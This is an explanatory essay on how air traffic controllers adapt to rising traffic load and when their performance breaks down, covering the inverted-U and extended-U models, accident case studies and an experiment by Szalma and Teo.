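# Performance breakdown when air traffic controllers run out of ways to adapt to load

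## Load, workload and the meaning of breakdown

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart and moving without needless delay. Traffic can multiply within an hour, but over much of the range a controller's results barely change, because controllers adapt as traffic builds. They say less to each pilot, put off minor jobs or pass a task to a colleague. Human factors specialists, who study how people perform inside technical systems, have examined this kind of adaptation in control rooms since the 1960s, and have also asked what happens when a controller has no further change left to make. Whoever runs the control room needs to know whether anyone can see the limit coming if results look normal until it is reached.

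### The controller's job

An air traffic authority divides its airspace into blocks called sectors and assigns each one to a controller or a pair of controllers. In a pair, the executive controller talks to the pilots while the planning controller arranges with neighbouring sectors how aircraft will enter and leave. Controllers must preserve separation, the minimum distance required between any two aircraft. In high-altitude airspace under radar, this is commonly five nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Controllers keep aircraft separated by issuing clearances, instructions such as a new altitude or heading, which the pilot reads back over the radio. When an aircraft reaches the edge of the sector, the controller hands it off to the next sector's controller.

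Controllers depend on what they call the picture, or "the flick", a working grasp of where every aircraft is and what each will do next. The US National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997) describes their work as a loop. The controller notices an event, such as a pilot's request or a change in the weather, works out what it means, updates the picture, chooses an action and later checks that the aircraft did as instructed. Keeping the picture current requires effort, and talking leaves less attention for it. The Council cites a finding that controllers who spend more than half their time communicating with pilots report that their awareness of the traffic suffers.

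A supervisor can split a busy sector between two controllers or have the flow of incoming aircraft restricted. According to SKYbrary's *Controller Workload*, a page on an aviation safety reference site, planners size a sector to what one controller can handle and leave room to split it or combine it with a neighbour when traffic differs from what they assumed. Edwards (2021) lists sector caps, traffic restrictions and fatigue breaks as the present protections and rates them very effective, but adds that researchers know less about how to intervene dynamically. Splitting a sector has drawbacks because the two controllers must coordinate, and each has an aircraft for a shorter time in which to build a mental picture of the traffic.

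The opposite move, combining positions, figured in the collision near Reagan National Airport in Washington on January 29, 2025, when a regional jet and an Army helicopter struck each other and 67 people died. One tower controller was covering both the local and helicopter positions. AP's *Investigator describes intense air traffic at time of deadly midair collision* (2026) reports the sequence that an investigator from the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident agency, described at a hearing. The controller felt a "little overwhelmed" when traffic rose to 10 aircraft, some 10 to 15 minutes before the collision, and found it manageable again after one or two helicopters left. The count reached 12 about 90 seconds before the collision. In its final report, summarised in CNN's *Chain of errors led to deadly midair collision near Washington, DC* (2026), the Board blamed "degraded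 performance" in the combined position, but also the placing of a helicopter route beside a runway approach and an overreliance on pilots seeing each other. The accident had too many causes to isolate the effect of traffic on the controller. It still bears on the question of warning, because the controller's sense of strain followed the traffic of the moment and eased minutes before the busiest point.

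### Load, workload and performance

Load is the work that comes to a controller from outside, namely the aircraft in the sector and whatever makes them harder or easier to handle. Many researchers call this "task load". Flow managers, who regulate how much traffic enters each sector, usually express load as the number of aircraft present or the number per hour. Schwarz and Rusitovic (2015) argue in *How much workload is workload?* that these counts leave out a good deal. Rusitovic, a controller at Austria's air traffic service, puts most weight on complexity, such as how many aircraft must climb or descend through the sector and how many he must turn to keep them clear of others.

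Workload is the effort and time a controller spends meeting the load. Performance is the result, including whether separation is kept and any errors or delays. The National Research Council distinguishes workload from performance and places the controller's choice of method between them, so the same load can produce different workloads with the same performance.

Controllers with the same traffic can have different workloads. Time-line analysis, a simple measure of workload, divides the time that tasks take by the time available. Suppose Anna and Ben each receive 30 aircraft an hour. Anna issues short, standard clearances and spends 80 seconds on each aircraft, so she is busy for 40 minutes of the hour, or 67 per cent. Ben looks for shortcuts to offer and double-checks each one. He spends 110 seconds on each aircraft, so he is busy for 55 minutes, or 92 per cent. Neither loses separation,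 and their hours look identical in the log. Four more aircraft an hour would raise Anna's workload to 76 per cent and Ben's to 104 per cent.

Ben may be no closer to breakdown than Anna. If he can switch to her method when he needs to, his hour, like hers, is full at 45 aircraft. If fatigue or inexperience ties him to the slow method, it is full at 32. The margin is the distance between the present load and the load at which breakdown begins, and it depends on the methods a controller still has in reserve. Ben's switch would be an adaptation, which is any change of method, standard or effort by which a person copes with a higher load. Real controllers do something similar. The French psychologist Jean-Claude Sperandio recorded in 1971 that they spend less time on each aircraft when traffic rises. Breakdown is the loss of acceptable performance once no further adaptation is available.

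Time-line analysis treats a fully occupied hour, or 100 per cent, as the ceiling on workload. This is a rough guide to the redline, the level of workload above which one should expect unacceptable performance. As the National Research Council notes, some tasks overlap without harm. A controller can easily talk to a pilot while scanning the radar, but not while listening to a colleague.

The same load can also affect one person differently on the same day. Rusitovic describes working the same position twice in a shift. In the late morning he handled the peak with ease and stayed ahead of the traffic. When the position reached the same peak in the evening, he still felt fine, but he caught himself missing pilots' first calls and having to ask them to repeat. By the flow managers' measures, the workload should have been the same both times. This is one man's recollection, unsupported by measurements,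 but it is a clear example of a latent decrement, a hidden loss that develops while the main result stays level. No aircraft came too close to another, but he had lost some of his attention to new arrivals.

### Three curves

We can compare theories of overload on a graph of performance against load. Load is the number of aircraft per hour, and performance is the percentage of aircraft that the controller handles correctly and on time. A horizontal line near the top marks the lowest acceptable performance.

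In the inverted U, performance is low when a controller has almost nothing to do and grows bored and inattentive. It rises to a peak at one best load, then falls as load increases further. Any change from the best load lowers performance, slightly at first and more as the distance grows.

Under graceful degradation, performance stays level until load reaches the controller's capacity, then declines gradually, without a sudden drop. If capacity is 30 aircraft an hour and 33 arrive, the controller handles 30 and three must wait, so performance is 91 per cent. It falls to 83 per cent at 36 arrivals and 67 per cent at 45.

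The remaining candidate is a plateau followed by a steep fall. Performance stays level across a wide range of load, then drops sharply when a little more is added, for example from 100 per cent at 30 aircraft to 98 at 32 and perhaps 40 at 34. The loss goes well beyond the excess aircraft, because the controller can no longer manage the ones that were easy half an hour earlier, as might happen after losing the mental picture of the traffic. In 1989 the psychologists Peter Hancock and Joel Warm proposed a related shape, the extended-U, which has a wide plateau and falls at both extremes of stress.

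These shapes differ in how much warning a supervisor could get from the results alone. On the inverted U, results worsen steadily once load passes the best point, so anyone who keeps good records can see the decline and act on it. Under graceful degradation, the first losses are small and come while most of the work is still going well. On a plateau, the score is the same at 12 aircraft as at 30, so it doesn't show how much margin is left. Any warning has to come from another measure, such as workload, which may climb steadily while the score stays flat.

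The shape of the curve also depends on which measure of performance is plotted. *Know your limits* (Szczukowski, 2015) describes a day in December 2012 when fog left Barcelona with a single runway for approaches. Delays averaged around 40 minutes. The surrounding sectors kept handing over aircraft, and the radio frequency became so congested that the approach controller could no longer coordinate or pass on estimates of the delay. Crews then began to report fuel emergencies. Plotted against load, delay that day would probably have risen gradually, while the controller's ability to tell crews how long they would wait would have dropped much more abruptly.

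### Three senses of "sudden"

People call a breakdown sudden for three largely unrelated reasons. It may be steep, when a small increase in load greatly reduces performance, fast, when it takes only minutes, or unannounced, when no observable sign came first.

Steepness describes how sharply performance falls as load rises, regardless of how long that takes. If traffic grows by one aircraft an hour, even a steep decline can take all afternoon. If a storm diverts 20 aircraft into the sector at once, performance can collapse in minutes even on a gentle curve. Whether a fall comes with warning depends on neither its steepness nor its speed. A car engine runs normally until the tank is empty and then stops. That fall is steep and fast, but the driver could have seen it coming on the fuel gauge for the previous hour. With the gauge disconnected, the engine stops in the same way but takes the driver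 by surprise.

An air traffic controller might stop offering shortcuts at 30 aircraft, start asking pilots to repeat themselves at 32 and lose track of the traffic at 34. A graph of separation would stay flat and then drop sharply, but a colleague at the next desk could have noticed the two earlier changes before the drop.

Whether a sign counts as a warning depends on who can notice it. Rusitovic felt fine while he was missing calls, so his planner or the pilots might have known before he did. Szczukowski, who works at Warsaw's Okecie airport, believes controllers can sense their own limit, but only very late. When they feel it approaching, he writes, it is "actually the last moment to stop". Both are experienced controllers reflecting on their own work, and neither offers measurements. In Barcelona, anyone on the frequency could hear the signs. By Szczukowski's account, the supervisors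 gave no support at all, so the overload kept building even after it was announced.

### What would count as evidence

To tell the curves apart, a researcher has to measure the same people at many levels of load, including levels beyond what they can handle. Few studies do this, often because they have a different purpose. In *Predicting Air Traffic Controller Workload from Eye-Tracking Data with Machine Learning*, Lemetti, Meyer and colleagues put 18 controllers through simulator runs at light, moderate and heavy load to estimate workload from eye movements. Three levels suit that purpose but are too few to establish the shape of a performance curve, since two good scores followed by a poorer one would fit a gentle slope, a cliff or the right-hand side of a hump.

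A study that covers enough load levels can distinguish the three curves. An inverted U requires a single best load, with measurably worse performance on either side and no flat stretch. Graceful degradation requires losses beyond capacity that grow roughly in proportion to the excess load. A plateau with a steep fall requires indistinguishable performance at several neighbouring load levels, followed by a large loss after one small increase.

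Averaging across controllers can hide sudden breakdown. Suppose ten controllers each break down abruptly, one at 31 aircraft an hour, the next at 32, and so on up to 40. The group's average then falls by a tenth of its original value at each step, which looks like graceful degradation even though none of the ten degraded gracefully. Identifying sudden breakdown therefore requires data on each controller.

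Records from real operations are a poor substitute for such an experiment. The National Research Council reports that a Canadian review of 217 incidents in 1990 found that most operational errors occurred when traffic complexity was low, and that American data gave similar results. A 1996 American study did appear to link errors with workload, at least at high levels. The Council concluded that the decline in performance that theory predicts when load exceeds a controller's capacity had proved "somewhat elusive" in operational settings, but it warned against assuming that no such decline exists. Controllers may spend many more hours in light traffic than near their limit, in which case raw error counts would be high in light traffic whatever the relationship between load and performance. Supervisors also split sectors and hold traffic back to keep controllers within their capacity, which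 leaves few observations of performance beyond it.

Each sense of "sudden" needs its own data. To measure steepness, researchers need only the loss per additional aircraft. To measure speed, they need timed results, so that they can count the minutes between the first loss and an unacceptable one. Showing that a breakdown came without warning is much harder, because researchers must have monitored the radio, the side tasks and the controller's own ratings as well as separation, and found no earlier sign of trouble. Showing that a sign does give warning is also demanding. The sign must appear before breakdowns and be mostly absent when none follows, since a supervisor who splits the sector at every raised voice will soon stop listening for them. It must also come early enough to use. Even an accurate sign is no help if it appears two minutes before a breakdown and bringing in and briefing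 a second controller takes ten.

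## How controllers hold performance level as load rises

If a controller changed nothing as traffic grew, the work would increase in proportion to the number of aircraft until time ran out, as it did for Ben in the calculation at 34 aircraft an hour. Working controllers adapt instead. Sperandio saw that a controller's method affects their workload, which in turn affects the method they choose.

### The regulation loop

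Suppose four extra aircraft enter a sector within a few minutes. At first the controller handles them like the rest, so her workload rises. When she starts to rush, or notices that two pilots are waiting to speak to her, she switches to a method that takes less time per aircraft, perhaps using a standard route instead of working out a shortcut. Her workload falls back, and every aircraft still crosses the sector safely. If more traffic arrives, she can switch to an even quicker method, and if traffic eases, she can return to offering shortcuts.

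Sperandio (1978), in *Regulation of Working Methods as a Function of Work-Load*, hypothesized that, for a given controller and task, some procedures take less effort than others, and that controllers use these more and more as demand rises. They also relax some of the quality standards they had set for themselves. In his account, this feedback prevents abrupt overload and delays saturation. It can only delay saturation, because the controller eventually reaches the least demanding procedure she knows.

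Controllers first drop the standards they set for themselves, so an outsider may not notice any change. A controller who stops working out shortcuts for aircraft breaks no rule, and the separation record looks the same.

The less demanding methods offset only part of the extra traffic. *The Complexity Construct in Air Traffic Control* (Mogford, Guttman and colleagues, 1995), a literature review for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a 1963 simulation in which Davis and colleagues ran approach traffic at four densities, from very light to near saturation. Controllers spent more total time on control activities and communication as density rose. This is compatible with Sperandio's finding that the time per aircraft falls. For example, if traffic rises from 6 aircraft to 12 while the time for each falls from 50 seconds to 35, the controller's busy time still rises from 300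 seconds to 420.

Researchers disagree about whether controllers adapt to keep their workload steady or their performance. The National Research Council describes a 1993 model by Rouse and colleagues, which implies that people keep their perceived workload within bounds, even if their performance suffers. The Council responds that controllers may instead change their procedures to keep performance acceptable, even if this does not minimise workload. It cites Sperandio's 1971 work in support, but his 1978 account of feedback that holds off overload seems closer to regulation of workload.

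A controller who limits her workload will report feeling much the same at 15 aircraft as at 10, while the quality of her service declines. If she instead maintains her results, her strain rises as traffic increases. Most controllers probably do some of each, so neither reported workload nor performance is safe to use alone as a warning.

### Why load does not fix workload

In Mogford and colleagues' model, traffic and sector layout create workload, but their effect depends on the controller's strategies, the quality of the equipment, and individual differences such as age and experience. Equipment can matter a good deal. A 1976 study by Kuhar and colleagues found that controllers handled more aircraft at the same work pace after American approach facilities installed an automated radar system called ARTS III. In 2007, the psychologist Shayne Loft and colleagues built a fuller model around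 strategy. In this model, load strongly affects workload, but the size of the effect depends on how controllers set priorities and regulate their own performance. They concluded that workload cannot be predicted well without also modelling those strategies.

The older approach was to calculate load from the traffic and look for a matching response in the controller. Hurst and Rose tried this in 1978 on 47 radar sectors around Boston and New York. Observers' ratings of how busy each controller seemed followed the peak traffic count but had no relationship to the load factors the researchers had calculated. The National Research Council's main objection is that this design treats the controller like a metal bar that stretches by a fixed amount under a given weight, when controllers can change their technique as load rises.

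Much of the work is also invisible. A controller silently working out whether two aircraft will conflict looks idle. The Council points out that counts of visible activity, such as talking and typing, can miss the demands of problem solving and decision making almost entirely. An observer may therefore underrate the workload of a quiet controller and overrate that of a talkative one with plenty of spare capacity.

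### What controllers give up

The Council names several adaptations, including dropping peripheral tasks, increasing the spacing between aircraft, stacking them in holding patterns and keeping them out of the sector. It doesn't rank them, and the same controller may shed tasks on one occasion and not on the next. A reasonable guess is that controllers give up what is optional first and what protects separation last. Only the first step has much direct support, from Sperandio's remark about self-imposed standards. The rest of the order is an inference from the purpose of each item.

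As load rises, controllers probably cut back first on services to pilots, such as shortcuts, smoother altitudes, and explanations of why a flight has to wait. Airlines lose time and fuel, but safety is unaffected.

Controllers also cut back on checking and monitoring as load rises. After issuing a clearance, a careful controller looks back a little later to confirm that the aircraft is following it. Under pressure, this second look comes late or not at all. Pilots nearly always comply, so skipping the check rarely causes a problem and easily becomes a habit. Arnegard (1991), in *Operator Strategies Under Varying Conditions of Workload*, found something similar outside air traffic control. Over time, people working on a resource management task developed a strategy that let them handle high workload more efficiently, but the strategy was also associated with errors of complacency. The parallel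 is loose, but it suggests that an efficient method can bring a particular kind of error even as overall efficiency improves.

Giving up planning ahead does more harm. A controller who sees ten minutes early that two aircraft will converge may need only one small speed change to keep them apart. If she notices only when they are two minutes apart, she may need to give both aircraft several urgent instructions, with readbacks. Giving up planning saves time at first but can soon add work, so it is a poor strategy in a long busy period.

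When a controller gives up her spare time depends on how early she shortens her methods. If she keeps using her most thorough method, she uses up her pauses before she shortens anything. If she shortens early, she keeps some pauses until no quicker method remains. Those pauses give her time to handle surprises, such as a pilot who reports a sick passenger and wants to turn back.

Unlike the other adaptations, increasing spacing, stacking and refusing entry reduce the controller's load without changing her method. The aircraft she keeps out still have to be somewhere, often in a neighbour's sector. In *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail*, Woods and Branlat describe a pattern called working at cross-purposes, in which people in different roles act in ways that help locally but harm the whole system. A controller who protects her own sector by filling the next one would fit this pattern.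 Her separation record would stay clean, but flights would be delayed or another controller would be overloaded.

### A ten-minute window

In a made-up example, a controller has a window of 10 minutes, or 600 seconds, and her full method takes 50 seconds per aircraft. She spends 15 of those seconds on extra service, 11 on checking and planning, and 24 on tasks she can't leave out, such as answering the first call, giving the necessary clearance and handing the aircraft off. With the full method, she can handle 12 aircraft. If she drops the extra service, each aircraft takes 35 seconds and she can handle 17. If she also drops the checking and planning, each takes 24 seconds and she can handle 25.

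Assume that she always uses the most thorough method that will fit the whole window.

| Aircraft arriving | Method | Seconds of work | Share of the window | Aircraft served | Methods that would fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Full | 300 | 50% | 6 | 3 |
| 12 | Full | 600 | 100% | 12 | 3 |
| 13 | Shortened | 455 | 76% | 13 | 2 |
| 17 | Shortened | 595 | 99% | 17 | 2 |
| 18 | Minimum | 432 | 72% | 18 | 1 |
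| 25 | Minimum | 600 | 100% | 25 | 1 |
| 26 | Minimum | 624 | 104% | 25 | 0 |

The controller serves every aircraft when up to 25 arrive in a window. As arrivals rise from 6 to 25, the number of methods that would fit in the window falls from three to one, but the count of aircraft served doesn't show this. The count first falls short of arrivals at 26, when no method fits. One aircraft then has to wait, and the next window starts with a backlog.

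At 12 aircraft she is fully occupied but could take 13 more, whereas at 18 she is busy for 72 per cent of the window and could take only seven more. A supervisor who judged her spare capacity by how busy she looked would therefore also be misled, and would think she had more room at 18 aircraft than at 12.

A real controller needn't switch methods all at once. With 14 aircraft she could give seven the full method and seven the shortened one, which takes 595 seconds in all. With 20 she could give ten the shortened method and ten the minimum, which takes 590. If she mixes methods like this, she is fully occupied or close to it from 12 aircraft to 25, and busyness is as flat as the count of aircraft served. But the average time per aircraft falls steadily, from 50 seconds at 12 aircraft to 40 at 15, 30 at 20 and 24 at 25. Sperandio suggested much the same in 1978, writing that progressive changes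 in procedure could serve researchers as indirect indices of load. To read the margin from such an index, researchers need to know how long this controller's shortest method takes. If her average is 30 seconds, she has little margin left when the minimum is 29 and plenty when it is 15.

The minimum time per aircraft can also change. If fatigue raises the controller's minimum from 24 seconds to 30, the most aircraft she can handle drops from 25 to 20, and at 18 aircraft her margin shrinks from seven to two. The example's least realistic assumptions are that the time per aircraft is fixed and that changing method takes no time or attention.

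### Paying with effort

A controller can also keep the same method and try harder. She can concentrate more, put off a break, or hold in her head what she would normally write down. This option is central to psychologist Robert Hockey's theory of compensatory control, which holds that people compare their performance with their goals and, when they fall short, either put in more effort or settle for less.

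Szalma and Teo (2012), in *Spatial and temporal task characteristics as stress*, summarise Hockey's three modes. In the engaged mode, a person makes an effort without distress, and more work may even improve performance by drawing them further into the task. In the strain mode, the person makes an effort with distress, and performance holds, or nearly holds, while workload and stress rise. In the disengaged mode, the person gives up on goals that seem out of reach, so effort, distress and performance all fall.

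Hockey called the loss during strain a latent decrement. Working harder for the same results can leave a person with too little energy for what comes next. Twenty minutes of strain may do no harm before a lull, but at the end of a long shift it may leave a controller unable to deal with an emergency she would have handled easily in the morning.

A measure of the main result cannot show the extra effort, because the effort keeps that result from falling. Szalma and Teo, drawing on work by Hancock in 1996, add that level performance under growing demands can mean either that a person is straining to keep up or that practice has made the task easier. Only a measure of workload would distinguish, for example, two trainees who both handle 20 aircraft cleanly after a month in a sector, one because she has learned its traffic patterns and the other through effort that leaves her exhausted.

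Disengagement can make even workload ratings misleading. When a controller stops trying to fit in late arrivals, her workload and performance may fall together, and she could truthfully report feeling less pressed than she did ten minutes earlier. Without a measure of performance, her rating would look like a sign of relief.

Hockey's account describes a controller's state better than it predicts it. Once demand exceeds capacity, the person may keep straining while performance declines, or may disengage, and according to Szalma and Teo this depends on whether the person chooses to put in more effort. Almost any outcome past that point fits one of Hockey's modes. Hockey did predict the shape of the decline, arguing that stress from a task produces graceful degradation, whereas Hancock and Warm allowed that the boundaries of their extended-U might be abrupt.

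### When the compensation runs out

Woods and Branlat use the medical term "decompensation" for what happens when a system exhausts its capacity to adapt as disturbances accumulate. In the first phase, a corrective process offsets a growing disturbance, so the measure people watch stays near normal. In the second, the process reaches its limit and the disturbance takes full effect. Someone who saw only the first phase can mistake the second for a sudden new problem.

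Comair Flight 3272, a twin-propeller Embraer airliner that crashed near Detroit on January 9, 1997, went through both phases within minutes. It was descending through icing conditions with the autopilot on. In its *Comair Findings*, the National Transportation Safety Board concluded that the trouble began with a thin layer of rough ice that built up gradually on the front edges of the wings, possibly too thin for the pilots to perceive.

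The FAA's *Embraer EMB-120RT* uses the flight data to reconstruct what followed. Controllers had told the crew to slow in steps to 150 knots and then to turn left. As the bank passed 23 degrees, the control wheel moved to the right, showing that the autopilot was steering against the roll, but the bank kept increasing. Soon after it passed 45 degrees, the stall warning activated and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft then rolled rapidly to 140 degrees, most of the way onto its back, and dived. All 29 people on board died.

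The aircraft was in growing trouble while the autopilot was still correcting. The clearest evidence was the force on the control wheel, which the pilots were not holding. The Board found that pilots flying by hand would likely have noticed that they needed increasing force to the right to hold the left bank they wanted, and could have sped up or otherwise acted in time. It concluded that crews must disengage the autopilot in icing conditions so they can feel how the ice is affecting the aircraft.

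Other clues were weak. Comair's manual listed an unexplained loss of 10 to 15 knots as a good indicator of ice for crews who couldn't see the wing, but on this approach the speed was falling because controllers had asked for it. The stall warning came too late because it was not adjusted for ice, which causes a wing to stall at a higher speed. The Board also thought the pilots might have saved the aircraft if a cockpit warning had sounded when the bank first exceeded the maximum the autopilot was designed to command.

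The masking was only part of the failure. The Board attributed the probable cause to the FAA for setting inadequate icing standards and not ensuring that airlines had proper de-icing procedures and minimum speeds. It listed the crew's decision to fly slowly in ice with the flaps retracted as a contributing factor.

A controller under load makes the corrections herself and feels how much effort they take. The Comair crew could not feel that effort because the autopilot was making the corrections. The controller's supervisor is in roughly the crew's position, because the screen shows that the aircraft are staying apart but not how hard she is working to keep them apart.

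## The extended-U model and its test

The extended-U model, which Hancock and Warm published in 1989, predicts that people become uncomfortable at one level of load and begin to fail only at a higher one. Discomfort would therefore give early warning to a supervisor who can see a controller's results but not her effort. Hancock and Warm proposed the model to replace the inverted U, which psychologists had used for decades to explain how stress affects performance, but which does not predict this warning.

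### The inverted U

Textbooks credit the inverted U to Yerkes and Dodson, who published an experiment on mice in 1908. The mice had to learn to tell two boxes apart and received electric shocks of varying strength for wrong choices. According to Diamond (2005), in *Cognitive, Endocrine and Mechanistic Perspectives on Non-Linear Relationships*, the mice did steadily better on an easy discrimination as their arousal rose. On harder ones, they improved up to a moderate level of arousal and did worse at the highest. The popular version leaves out the effect of difficulty and shows an inverted U for every task.

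The curve became a law of human behaviour much later. According to *En artikkel for alle arstider* (2017), a Norwegian history of the paper, early authors cited it only occasionally, to support the idea of an optimal level of punishment, drive or motivation. Interest revived in the 1950s, when the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that the brain has a general state of arousal, which stimulation from inside or outside the body can raise. Noise, heat and heavy traffic could then be plotted on the same horizontal axis as sources of arousal. *From law to folklore*, a critique of the law's use in managing stress at work, finds the evidence for it inadequate and considers how the simple graph helped to spread it.

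Hancock and Ganey (2003), in *From the Inverted-U to the Extended-U*, argue for abandoning the Yerkes-Dodson law. They point out that Yerkes and Dodson studied animals learning under compulsion, which bears only distantly on people working under stress. They also criticise its inverted-U curve as a description of performance and consider the idea of a single level of arousal a failure. If arousal were one thing, loud noise and stifling heat would affect people in much the same way, but they don't.

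The inverted U is also hard to prove wrong. If a controller misses more calls at 20 aircraft than at 15, a defender can say that both loads are to the right of the peak. If she misses fewer, both are to the left, and if she misses the same number, the peak is between them. Unless someone measures arousal or locates the peak in advance, no result counts against the curve. The National Research Council's *Tactical Display for Soldiers* (1997), a report on infantry equipment, calls the theory untestable. The Council writes that the theory can help a scientist explain a confusing result but is of little use to a platoon leader who has to predict what will happen.

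Some of the support for the curve in people came from experiments on heat. In a study Norman Mackworth published in 1950, people watched a clock hand and reported each time it made a double jump. They worked at one of four effective temperatures, a measure that combines heat, humidity and air movement. They did best at 26°C and worse at 21, 31 and 36°C, which looks like a hump. Hancock (1986), in *Sustained Attention Under Thermal Stress*, noticed that 26°C was the only one of the four at which the watchers' deep body temperature held steady. At 21°C, wearing only gym shorts in moving air, they cooled by an average of 0.6°C over two hours. At the two highest temperatures they warmed up, because above about 29°C the body cannot fully compensate for the heat.

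Hancock concluded that attention suffers when the body can't hold its temperature steady. If so, people do equally well across the range of temperatures they can cope with, whereas Mackworth's results seemed to show a peak. Mackworth tested only four temperatures, too few to tell a plateau from a peak. Hancock grants that the early experiments fit both interpretations, but argues that most later experiments favour his.

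### How the model works

Hancock and Warm (1989), in *A Dynamic Model of Stress and Sustained Attention*, extend the idea of a range of successful coping from body temperature to performance in general. Szalma and Teo describe the model's three elements as input, adaptation and output. Input is everything the surroundings demand of a person, regardless of how the person reacts. For a controller, it includes the number of aircraft, the heat of the room and the noise on the radio. Adaptation covers the responses that people have in common, such as releasing stress hormones, becoming more alert and sizing up the situation, so the word means more here than a change of working method. Output is what a particular person then does, which depends on skill and ways of coping. Anna and Ben, who each received 30 aircraft an hour, had the same input but different outputs.

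Hancock and Warm regard the task itself as the main source of stress, whereas many earlier researchers looked for it in the surrounding conditions, such as heat, noise or fatigue. Hancock and Warm treat those conditions as additions. On this view, traffic is a stressor in the same sense as heat, and the two can combine. An experiment Carlson published in 1961, which Hancock reviewed, is an early example of task and heat combining. People monitored displays of low, intermediate and high complexity at effective temperatures of 20°C and 33°C. The heat made little difference with the two simpler displays, but people missed many more signals with the most complex one. This is weak evidence, because only five of the nine participants completed the full series.

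*Cognitive Resilience to Psychological Stress in Military Personnel* describes how people stay on the plateau in this model. Attention is limited, and a person under stress protects performance by giving the task more of it, while the body protects itself through processes such as sweating. Small stresses therefore don't affect performance. Once a stress exceeds what attention and the body can absorb, the person becomes unstable, meaning that further demands start to have effects they didn't have before.

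Hancock and Warm divide the demands of a task into information rate and information structure. Rate covers everything to do with time, including how often events arrive, how long each lasts and how long the task continues. Structure is how the information is arranged in space and what that arrangement means to the person. If one controller handles 30 aircraft an hour on two parallel routes and another handles 30 an hour that all cross at one point, they face the same rate but different structures.

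Researchers could in principle draw the two demands as arrows and add them to find the controller's state, but no common unit exists for converting extra aircraft an hour into crossing points. Hancock and Warm also expected the two demands to interact, so that a higher rate would do more harm when the structure was already difficult. Szalma and Teo think it is too early to write a general formula.

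### Comfort before performance

The extended-U model is a set of nested curves. The narrowest marks the normal zone, where a person handles changes in load without noticing. The comfort zone surrounds it, and there the person makes an effort but doesn't find it stressful. In the third zone, workload and stress rise but performance holds. Hancock and Warm call the outer edge of this zone the limit of psychological adaptation, and performance declines once load passes it. Physiological adaptation fails last, for example when a person loses consciousness in extreme heat.

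With invented thresholds, a controller's zones on the high side of the curve might look like this.

| Aircraft in the sector | The controller's state | The results |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 12 | Normal zone, no extra effort | Good |
| 13 to 18 | Comfort zone, effort without distress | Good, perhaps slightly better |
| 19 to 24 | Comfort has failed, workload and stress rise | Good |
| 25 or more | Psychological adaptation has failed | Errors and delays |

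The warning comes between 19 and 24 aircraft, when the controller already feels the strain but still keeps aircraft safely separated. Its usefulness depends on how wide that range is and how fast traffic builds. If traffic grows by one aircraft every five minutes, the controller has half an hour between the first discomfort and the first failure. If a storm sends seven aircraft into the sector at once when she has 18, she has no time. The supervisor also has to learn of the discomfort, so the controller must notice it and be willing to report it.

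Szalma and Teo count discomfort as a failure of adaptation even when the work is still going well, because of the strain that effort causes. Hockey called this strain a latent decrement.

The model has a similar set of thresholds on the low side, where a person has too little to do. Hancock and Warm placed vigilance, or watching for rare events over a long period, on this side. Later research found that vigilance is stressful and imposes a high workload, so much of it seems to belong on the overload side. According to Szalma and Teo, direct evidence for a low-side failure is still lacking for tasks that require complex thinking. Reviews of air traffic incidents have found many errors in light traffic, which the low side of the model would explain if it were confirmed.

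### A gradual or an abrupt edge

Hancock and Warm did not settle what happens at each threshold. The boundary may be continuous, with performance declining smoothly from that point, or discontinuous, with a person jumping from one state to another at what mathematicians call a catastrophe cusp. In both cases comfort fails before performance, but if a supervisor missed the discomfort, only a smooth decline would provide a second warning, because small errors would come before large ones.

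In *Performance at the Very Edge*, Hancock (2009) proposed that performance stays relatively stable as stress increases, up to a critical point, and he focused on what people can do close to that point. He wrote that functions relating stress to capacity have traditionally shown performance degrading gracefully above an optimal point instead.

The case for graceful degradation goes back to Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow, who proposed in 1975 that people divide limited mental resources among tasks. As Szalma and Teo explain, Norman and Bobrow call a task resource-limited while more attention improves it, and data-limited when the quality of the information limits performance. For example, a controller who can't make out a call through static gains nothing by listening harder. If each aircraft gets slightly less attention as traffic grows, and the controller handles it slightly worse as a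 result, performance will decline gradually.

The disagreement is largely about what happens to a job that receives slightly too little attention. The controller in the ten-minute window needed at least 24 seconds for each aircraft. When 26 arrive and she takes them in order, she handles 25, or 96 per cent, and one waits. If she divided her 600 seconds equally, each aircraft would get about 23 seconds and she would finish none of them. No controller would divide her time for clearances like that, but she might well do so when monitoring, looking at each aircraft too briefly to work out where it is going. With the same shortage of time, performance therefore declines gradually if she drops one aircraft but collapses if she divides her time among all of them.

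### The experiment with 318 students

Few researchers have tested the model directly, although by Hancock's own account the 1989 paper ranks ninth among all those its journal has published. In 1993 Hancock and Caird had people click on a series of shrinking circles. Longer sequences and faster shrinking worsened performance and raised workload, but Hancock and Caird didn't examine how performance and workload were related. In 2008 Oron-Gilad and colleagues studied police officers in firearms training, but had no control over the demands of the task.

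Szalma and Teo varied information rate and structure in their experiment. The 318 participants, all psychology students, watched a screen for two-digit numbers whose digits were equal or differed by one, such as 54 or 99, and pressed the space bar when they saw one. Numbers could appear in eight places on the screen, which Szalma and Teo called displays. Structure was the number of displays the students had to watch, which was 1, 2, 4 or 8, and a red outline marked these displays before each condition. The rate was 8, 12, 16 or 20 events a minute. Each student worked at only one rate but with all four numbers of displays, in varying order. Each condition lasted 12 minutes, of which the first three were practice.

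After each condition, the students rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, which averages six ratings from 0 to 100 for things like mental demand, time pressure and frustration. They also completed a stress questionnaire. Each cell below gives the percentage of targets they detected, followed by their average workload rating.

| Events a minute | 1 display | 2 displays | 4 displays | 8 displays |
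|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 95% / 23 | 89% / 30 | 87% / 34 | 55% / 53 |
| 12 | 93% / 25 | 88% / 29 | 75% / 37 | 51% / 51 |
| 16 | 90% / 27 | 86% / 31 | 74% / 39 | 49% / 52 |
| 20 | 88% / 30 | 76% / 37 | 63% / 44 | 28% / 56 |

With eight displays, detection barely changed from 8 to 16 events a minute, then fell from 49 per cent at 16 to 28 per cent at 20. As a rough standard for graceful degradation, if 16 events a minute were exactly as many as the students could manage, at 20 they would miss only the excess and keep four-fifths of their score, or 39 per cent. They did clearly worse than that. With one, two and four displays, they stayed above the equivalent figures of 72, 69 and 59 per cent. The steep fall that Hancock and Warm thought possible therefore appeared only with eight displays, the hardest condition, and only between 16 and 20 events a minute.

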